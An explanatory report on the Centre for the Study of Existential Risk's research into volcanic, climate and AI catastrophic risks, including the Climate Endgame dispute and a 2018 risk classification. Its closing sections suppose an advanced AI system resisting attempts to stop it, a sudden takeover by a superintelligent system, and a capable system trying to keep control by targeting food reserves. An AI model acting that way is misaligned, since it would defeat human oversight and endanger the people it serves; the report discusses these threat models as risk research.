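The *Nature* comment attracted interest from other volcanologists, but no organisation existed to coordinate them. Cassidy and Mani therefore set up a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance. In their announcement, *Introducing* (2025), they said the charity had registered in the UK that year and raised more than £92,000 in money and in-kind support. It had also run a pilot education programme in northern Indonesia, and a UN report on disaster risk had featured its policy brief.

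The founders sought £85,400 for 2026. The largest item was £35,000 to help Indonesian schools prepare for eruptions. They also budgeted £23,300 for a part-time salary and running costs, £15,000 for a study of monitoring and preparedness in Bolivia, and £11,000 for a policy event in Geneva. Much of this would help people who live near volcanoes, even if no eruption becomes a global disaster. The charity also wants to work with insurers, airlines and shipping companies, which relates more closely to the argument about pinch points.

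In November 2025, the Ethiopian volcano Hayli Gubbi erupted for the first time in recorded history, and its ash drifted into the airspace of northern India. The eruption illustrated the founders' concern about neglected volcanoes. Asked about the charity, Cassidy said that with good instruments, scientists might be able to forecast a huge eruption days or weeks ahead but would struggle to predict its size. Nobody has monitored a volcano before an eruption of magnitude 7 or above.

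Mani's research also extends beyond volcanoes. With Cassidy, Luke Kemp and others, she co-wrote *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler et al., 2026), a review of which places could best withstand a global catastrophe. It covers 152 documents on seven dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics, geomagnetic storms and large eruptions. It found no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. The review included factors even if only one document had linked them to resilience, so its list of promising countries is only a rough guide.

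### How warming could contribute to a catastrophe

CSER's climate researchers are also interested in how one disaster leads to another. In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2021), SJ Beard and colleagues argued that nobody could yet verify claims that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity. To investigate such claims, they offered a framework that combines Avin's classification of catastrophes with research on planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's natural systems stay reasonably stable.

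Beard and colleagues used the framework to describe a possible "global systems death spiral", in which failing ecosystems and failing societies make each other worse. For instance, hungry people might clear forests for farmland, and the loss of the forests might damage later harvests. The paper does not estimate how likely such a spiral is.

In *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Kemp and ten co-authors, several of them prominent climate scientists, asked whether warming could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They called the question "dangerously underexplored" and defined extreme climate change as warming of at least 3 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2100.

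Kemp and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence that catastrophic climate change is neglected. Research that Kemp had co-written used text searches of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and found less coverage of warming above 3 °C than its likelihood would justify. In a separate review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports had been about catastrophic climate change. Kemp and colleagues attribute the neglect to a focus on the Paris Agreement's targets of 1.5 °C and 2 °C, the difficulty of complex risk assessments, and a scientific culture that avoids drama.

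Kemp and colleagues also argued that high warming was a real possibility. On the trajectory of the time, they expected warming of between 2.1 °C and 3.9 °C by 2100. The amount depends heavily on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the IPCC considered likely to be between 2.5 °C and 4 °C. Thawing permafrost or the loss of forests could add more greenhouse gases. One simulation suggested that very high carbon dioxide levels could break up low cloud layers and add about 8 °C, though they acknowledged that such effects are largely speculative.

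Warming could lead to catastrophe in several ways. It could directly set off another disaster, such as a war or an epidemic. It could strain food, water and economies at the same time until several systems fail together. It could also leave humanity too weak to recover from a separate catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. Kemp and colleagues call this last danger "latent risk" because it might do little harm until something else goes wrong.

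Food is the most concrete example. In the four largest maize-producing regions, the annual chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues also studied historical cases and found that climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many societies. They treated this evidence with caution because modern trade can relieve local shortages in ways that were not available to earlier societies.

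Their research agenda has four parts:

- the long-term behaviour of a much hotter Earth
- the ways in which warming could cause mass death and illness
- the weaknesses of societies, and how their responses could make matters worse
- "integrated catastrophe assessments" that combine climate change with other dangers

For the last of these, they suggested running standard disaster scenarios through models of food, trade and finance to find where shortages would appear. They also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

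### The dispute over extreme scenarios

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios but disputed the claim that researchers neglect them. The two highest-emission pathways, which Burgess and colleagues consider implausible, made up about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. They also criticised a pathway that Kemp and colleagues had used, because it assumes a world in 2100 that relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. *Climate Endgame* includes a projection, based on that pathway, that two billion people could live in extremely hot areas by 2070, compared with 30 million today.

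Burgess and colleagues regard a middle pathway, with 2.1 °C to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, as a more plausible high-end case. They cite estimates that this would cost 2% to 15% of global output in 2100, in a world that would probably still be much richer than today's. They also warn that fear of catastrophe can lead to terrible policies, such as China's one-child policy, which followed predictions of disastrous overpopulation.

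In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) conceded that such high emissions appeared unlikely. But they argued that the same temperatures could still occur if the climate responded more strongly than expected or emissions continued for longer. They also distinguished high warming from catastrophe, since a fragile society might collapse at a lower temperature.

Both sides can be right about neglect, because the literature can contain too many implausible emissions scenarios and also too little research on collapse. For example, a scientist can use a very high emissions pathway to estimate crop yields without asking whether a food shortage would start a war.

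The reply's attempt at a number is much less convincing. Kemp and colleagues listed five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the human response. If each layer independently had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, they reasoned, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about 5%:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

This assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough. But high emissions would not cause a catastrophe if the climate responded weakly and societies coped. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail, the same assumptions would give a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The true probability is presumably between these extremes, and the 1% figure is only an illustration.

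Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, supported the research but feared that it could make climate change look unsolvable and discourage people from acting. They wanted communities to take part in developing solutions. *Climate Endgame* had already considered the effect of frightening messages and found the evidence mixed.

The hottest futures now look less likely, mostly because energy and policy have changed. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that current policies gave about a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2.8 °C this century. The scientists who design scenarios for the next generation of climate models have also dropped the old highest-emissions pathway as implausible. Burgess and colleagues were therefore largely right about emissions. But with about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2.8 °C, warming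 could plausibly still reach the 3 °C threshold in *Climate Endgame*.

The climate's response is still uncertain. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity made the worst outcomes less likely, although feedbacks and tipping points could still add to warming. Kemp and colleagues had already used that range in 2022. Some scientists, including James Hansen, have since argued for a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C, above the range the IPCC considers likely.

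### Looking beyond the size of the hazard

The volcano and climate researchers both consider exposure and vulnerability as well as the size of the hazard. CSER reprinted the pinch-point paper with a new summary as Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions*. According to that summary, earlier researchers were wrong to ignore exposure and vulnerability. *Climate Endgame* defines risk in terms of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the human response, which can reduce or worsen the harm.

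In the 1690s, Scotland, Finland and Norway all suffered cold weather, failed harvests and very high mortality. Historians of volcanic climate shocks have studied the decade closely. Boyd and Cassidy report that imported grain and political conditions seem to have spared Norway some of the harm.

Governments cannot stop a volcanic eruption, but they can still limit warming by cutting emissions, and research on how to survive a hotter world is no substitute for those cuts. The two hazards can also interact. Some climate models suggest that an eruption the size of Pinatubo's would cool the surface more in a warmer world than in a pre-industrial one, and it could come when heat and drought have already reduced the world's food reserves.

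## How the comparison with other hazards entered CSER's AI work

In 2018, *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and four colleagues, put AI and natural hazards into a single CSER scheme. It classifies every possible catastrophe by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people don't prevent or contain it. Wintle led the first bioengineering scan, and the other authors included Sutherland, Rees and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

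### The 2018 classification

A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues sort these systems into seven groups. The lowest levels cover cells, organs and the physical conditions for life, which people need to stay alive. The highest include the food and health systems, which keep the population at its present size. The scheme builds on research into planetary boundaries, which comes from environmental science.

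Avin and colleagues look separately at how harm spreads, because a crop failure in one region is not a global catastrophe. Wind and water can carry dust or toxins, germs can spread through airports, and malicious code can spread through the internet. Harm spreads especially fast when something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm, enters a network built by people.

Failures of prevention range from one person's poor judgement to a lack of international cooperation. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it.

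They apply the scheme to eight scenarios, including a volcanic super-eruption, an engineered pathogen and weaponised AI. Suppose the AI weapon is a program that attacks computer systems. Their remarks on cyberattacks then allow a comparison with the eruption:

| | Super-eruption | AI-driven cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | Food production, for lack of sunlight | Health care, security, power and water |
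| How it spreads | Particles in the atmosphere | Digital networks, perhaps with code that copies itself |
| Why people fail to contain it | No food source that works without sunlight | Weak security, or regulators with a stake in the technology |

A volcanic eruption could leave huge numbers of people hungry by darkening fields, and a cyberattack could do the same by stopping the machines that process and deliver food. But the two disasters may need different defences. Avin and colleagues suggest producing food without sunlight, which would help after an eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. If the factories that made this food depended on the power grid, a cyberattack could shut them down too.

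Two other measures on their list suit the AI weapon better: making digital systems more resilient and restricting the spread of risky technologies. Such restrictions could also help against engineered pathogens, so for prevention, at least, AI has more in common with biotechnology than with volcanoes.

The scheme does not include probabilities, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure does not deserve priority just because it helps against several hazards. The scheme also has no obvious place for hazards that react to people's defences. Unlike volcanic ash, a human attacker or an AI system with goals of its own might look for a way around a defence such as a food reserve. Avin and colleagues mention accidents with advanced AI, but the only AI scenario among their eight involves a weapon.

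Researchers who classify AI risks alone make finer distinctions. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that different catastrophes dominate at different stages of AI development, and that each stage needs its own approach to safety. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), another scheme sorts AI risks by who is accountable, a question that does not arise with volcanoes. Its categories include wilful indifference and weaponisation by states.

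Avin and colleagues called advanced AI scenarios "more speculative" than nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, and the 2024 reprint kept the phrase. It now looks dated, because AI systems already operate with high autonomy as of 2026, according to the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Autonomous AI is therefore no longer speculative, although a global catastrophe caused by it still is, as is nuclear winter. In one of the government's scenarios, AI advances rapidly, competing developers neglect safety, and misaligned systems (those with goals people did not intend) pose severe risks.

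### From hazards to the global system

In 2025, Constantin Arnscheidt and eleven co-authors, most of them from CSER, moved further away from lists of hazards. The group included Mani, Kemp and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who mainly study volcanoes, societal collapse and AI respectively. Like the centre's volcano researchers, they objected that earlier work had neglected vulnerability. They argued that almost every global catastrophe would act through the "global system", their term for the worldwide network of economic, social and political relations and the materials that flow through it.

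Arnscheidt and his co-authors divide the sources of catastrophic risk into hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. Amplification makes the damage from an initial event much larger. For instance, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk, a term *Climate Endgame* had also used, lies dormant until conditions change.

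To explain amplification, they picture the world as a ball resting in a valley, which is shallower when the world is more vulnerable. Small shocks push the ball up the slope and it rolls back, but a large enough shock pushes it over the ridge, and it then keeps rolling towards a much worse state without any further push.

They think the valley is getting shallower because the world is more interconnected and less diverse, and because people depend more on technology that no single person fully understands. They borrow an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

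Arnscheidt and his co-authors offer good evidence for the three trends but much less for their combined effect. They acknowledge that the same trends protect people from smaller shocks. They suggest that the danger of a global catastrophe has grown but do not measure it.

In their account, an eruption comes from outside the global system, whereas AI is partly a hazard that the system itself creates, as commercial and geopolitical pressures drive a handful of companies to race each other. The damage from AI could also become catastrophic well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks), for example if AI destabilises economies or adds to biological and nuclear dangers. When farmers rely more on AI, the food system also becomes more dependent on technology, and so more vulnerable.

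The later parts of the paper propose backups for critical infrastructure, government offices responsible for global risk, and a search for places where a small intervention could have a large effect. For AI, the paper points to computing power. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which makes the supply easier for governments to control but also, as the volcano researchers' scenario for Taiwan shows, easier to disrupt.

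Arnscheidt and his co-authors admit that talking about systems can hide human responsibility, and that some parts of the system create far more risk than others. They recommend speaking of one overall global catastrophic risk, to which many things contribute, rather than of separate risks. This is a useful corrective, but without estimates of the contributions, a funder cannot use it to decide whether to spend the next million pounds on AI or on food reserves.

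CSER has also taken this way of thinking to governments. Its researchers contributed to a United Nations report on hazards that could escalate globally, and they are working with the G20 on governing systemic risk.

### AI on farms and in the military

Asaf Tzachor, a co-author of the pinch-point paper, led the AI study that most resembles it. In February 2022, he published an analysis of AI in agriculture with Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two agricultural researchers. They warned that commercial farms could come to rely on a few machine-learning platforms, which would become central points of failure. If the same algorithms irrigated, fertilised and inspected huge areas of a single crop, one faulty model could damage the soil and ruin harvests across those areas.

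They supported the warning with two cyberattacks from 2021, one on JBS, the world's largest meat processor, and one on NEW Cooperative, which supplies feed grain for 11 million farm animals in the US. These attacks are good evidence that food companies are vulnerable to hackers, but weaker evidence about AI, because the criminals attacked ordinary computer systems. The platforms named in the study, TensorFlow and PyTorch, are programming tools. Two farms can use PyTorch to run different models, so an error on one farm need not affect the other. A shared model or a sabotaged software update would be more dangerous.

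Tzachor and his co-authors drew on biology more openly in this study. They wanted developers to test farm AI in "digital sandboxes", closely supervised settings where a failure would do little harm, and cited the biosafety rules for genetic research as a precedent. They also recommended horizon scanning for long-term side effects, such as soil damage caused by software that optimises only for yield.

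In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, Matthijs Maas and two colleagues compared military AI with existing weapons of mass destruction, and the comparison affected their conclusions. They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because making enough of them would be difficult and expensive. They were more worried that AI in and around nuclear weapons systems could make escalation more likely, and described six ways this could happen.

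CSER also used expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements, for AI. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), submitted as evidence to the UK Cabinet Office, says the centre regularly ran such exercises on both biotechnology and the misuse of AI. The organisers brought in varied experts and used a "red team" to widen the range of scenarios. The red team resembles the devil's advocates in the 2020 bioengineering scan, but red teams are also common in the military and in computer security, so the AI researchers may not have got the idea from the biologists. The submission mentions the full horizon-scanning procedure in connection with critical systems such as ecosystems, not AI.

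Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone developed a method that uses expert judgement to find early warning signs, or "canaries", that AI is about to become much more transformative, so that governments have time to prepare.

### How much influence the other hazards had

CSER makes the broadest claim for the 2018 paper's influence in the introductory note to Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, where it credits the paper with providing a "conceptual and methodological framework for much of CSER's research". CSER does not say there whether that includes its AI research. The clearest example of the paper's influence is in climate research, where Beard and colleagues built the classification into their own framework.

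The classification and the farming study also had two researchers in common, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded both, according to the paper's acknowledgements and AIhub's *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022). Maas had written about hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures with two legal scholars in Copenhagen before he joined CSER and worked on military AI there. His case is evidence that ideas about disasters reached the AI work, though he need not have learned them from CSER's volcano or climate researchers.

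The 2021 evidence to the Cabinet Office provides a more direct test, because Mani and several AI researchers wrote it together. In the general sections, they recommend the 2018 classification, ask the government to consider vulnerabilities and pinch points, and support capabilities that are useful in many emergencies. Their AI recommendations are quite different and include outside audits, the sharing of incident reports, secure hardware and the systematic monitoring of AI progress. These rest largely on earlier AI research and do not depend on any knowledge of volcanoes.

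Avin's other work supports the same conclusion. He was a main author of a report on the malicious use of AI, published in February 2018, the month a journal accepted the classification. The report organised its material by digital, physical and political security rather than by critical systems and spread mechanisms.

The centre's history is another reason for doubt. The founders' 2012 statement listed AI first, six years before the classification, and much of the AI work developed with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Ó hÉigeartaigh also held a post. Existential risk research as a whole owes a good deal to people who were worried about AI, so some of the influence ran from AI to the study of other hazards.

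Systems thinking also came partly from other fields. Beard and Torres (2024) trace its rise in existential risk research to contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and treat the 2018 classification as one of its key sources. Visitors to CSER brought comparisons between hazards too. In *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, CSER advertised a talk about assessing all global catastrophic risks together, with AI as the example.

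Research on the other hazards probably had a modest influence on CSER's AI work. The influence is clearest where AI enters an older dangerous or fragile system, such as nuclear command or farming, and hard to find in the work on how to audit, monitor or control AI itself. None of these documents shows that a finding about eruptions or the climate changed a CSER researcher's view of how dangerous AI is.

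### Whether AI is comparable at all

Many people who worry about AI would say this is right, because AI differs from the other hazards in important ways. The first difference is that there is no record of advanced AI systems escaping human control across whole societies. Volcanologists can count sulphate layers in ice, and even nuclear war has a history of crises and false alarms. Maas and colleagues cite models that put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year, which would mean a chance of nearly 60% over the lifetime of a child born today. That figure is very uncertain, but researchers can at least argue about past events.

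An advanced AI system might also act against attempts to stop it, which an eruption cannot do. Avin led the work on the general classification, but in Fundación Innovación Bankinter's *What if AI spirals out of control?* he warns that AI might pursue goals that clash irreversibly with humanity's. Terrorists and generals also adapt to defences, but people can arrest a terrorist or negotiate with a general. It is not clear what would work against an AI system more capable than people.

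The case for putting most of the effort into AI also depends on its share of the danger. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave rough estimates of the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Hazard | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
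| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |

On these figures, a project that cut the AI risk by a hundredth would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, while eliminating the supervolcano risk would lower it by 0.01 points. Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. But even if his AI estimate were three times too high and his supervolcano estimate three times too low, the AI risk would still be more than a hundred times as large.

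If the estimates are roughly right, that is a strong argument for giving AI priority. But the AI figure is Ord's personal judgement, made before today's systems existed. The estimates also cover only existential catastrophes. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Ord's case relies on longtermism, an ethical view that puts great weight on humanity's distant future. For someone who cares mainly about preventing hundreds of millions of deaths this century, a large eruption or a failed harvest matters more than the table suggests. Some CSER researchers think the field's emphasis on AI and biotechnology is already out of proportion.

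The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who is not at CSER, offers a different reason to compare AI with other hazards. She distinguishes a "decisive" AI catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. CSER's climate researchers think about warming in a similar way, and Arnscheidt and his co-authors cite her work.

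*What could go wrong?*, a post in the newsletter *Existential Crunch*, describes a report that compares AI with other escalating hazards. Their shared characteristics include self-propagation, cascading effects and an ability to bypass established emergency responses. These fit a pandemic well, but a volcanic eruption does not copy itself or have a technological origin.

CSER's usual answer is that resilience helps against several hazards at once, a point Amadae repeated in 2026. Whether that applies to AI depends largely on how an AI catastrophe would unfold. If AI systems caused a long power failure or a financial collapse, food reserves, spare equipment and working institutions could keep people alive while they repaired the damage. If a highly capable system were trying to keep control, the same reserves might only delay the harm, and the system could target them.
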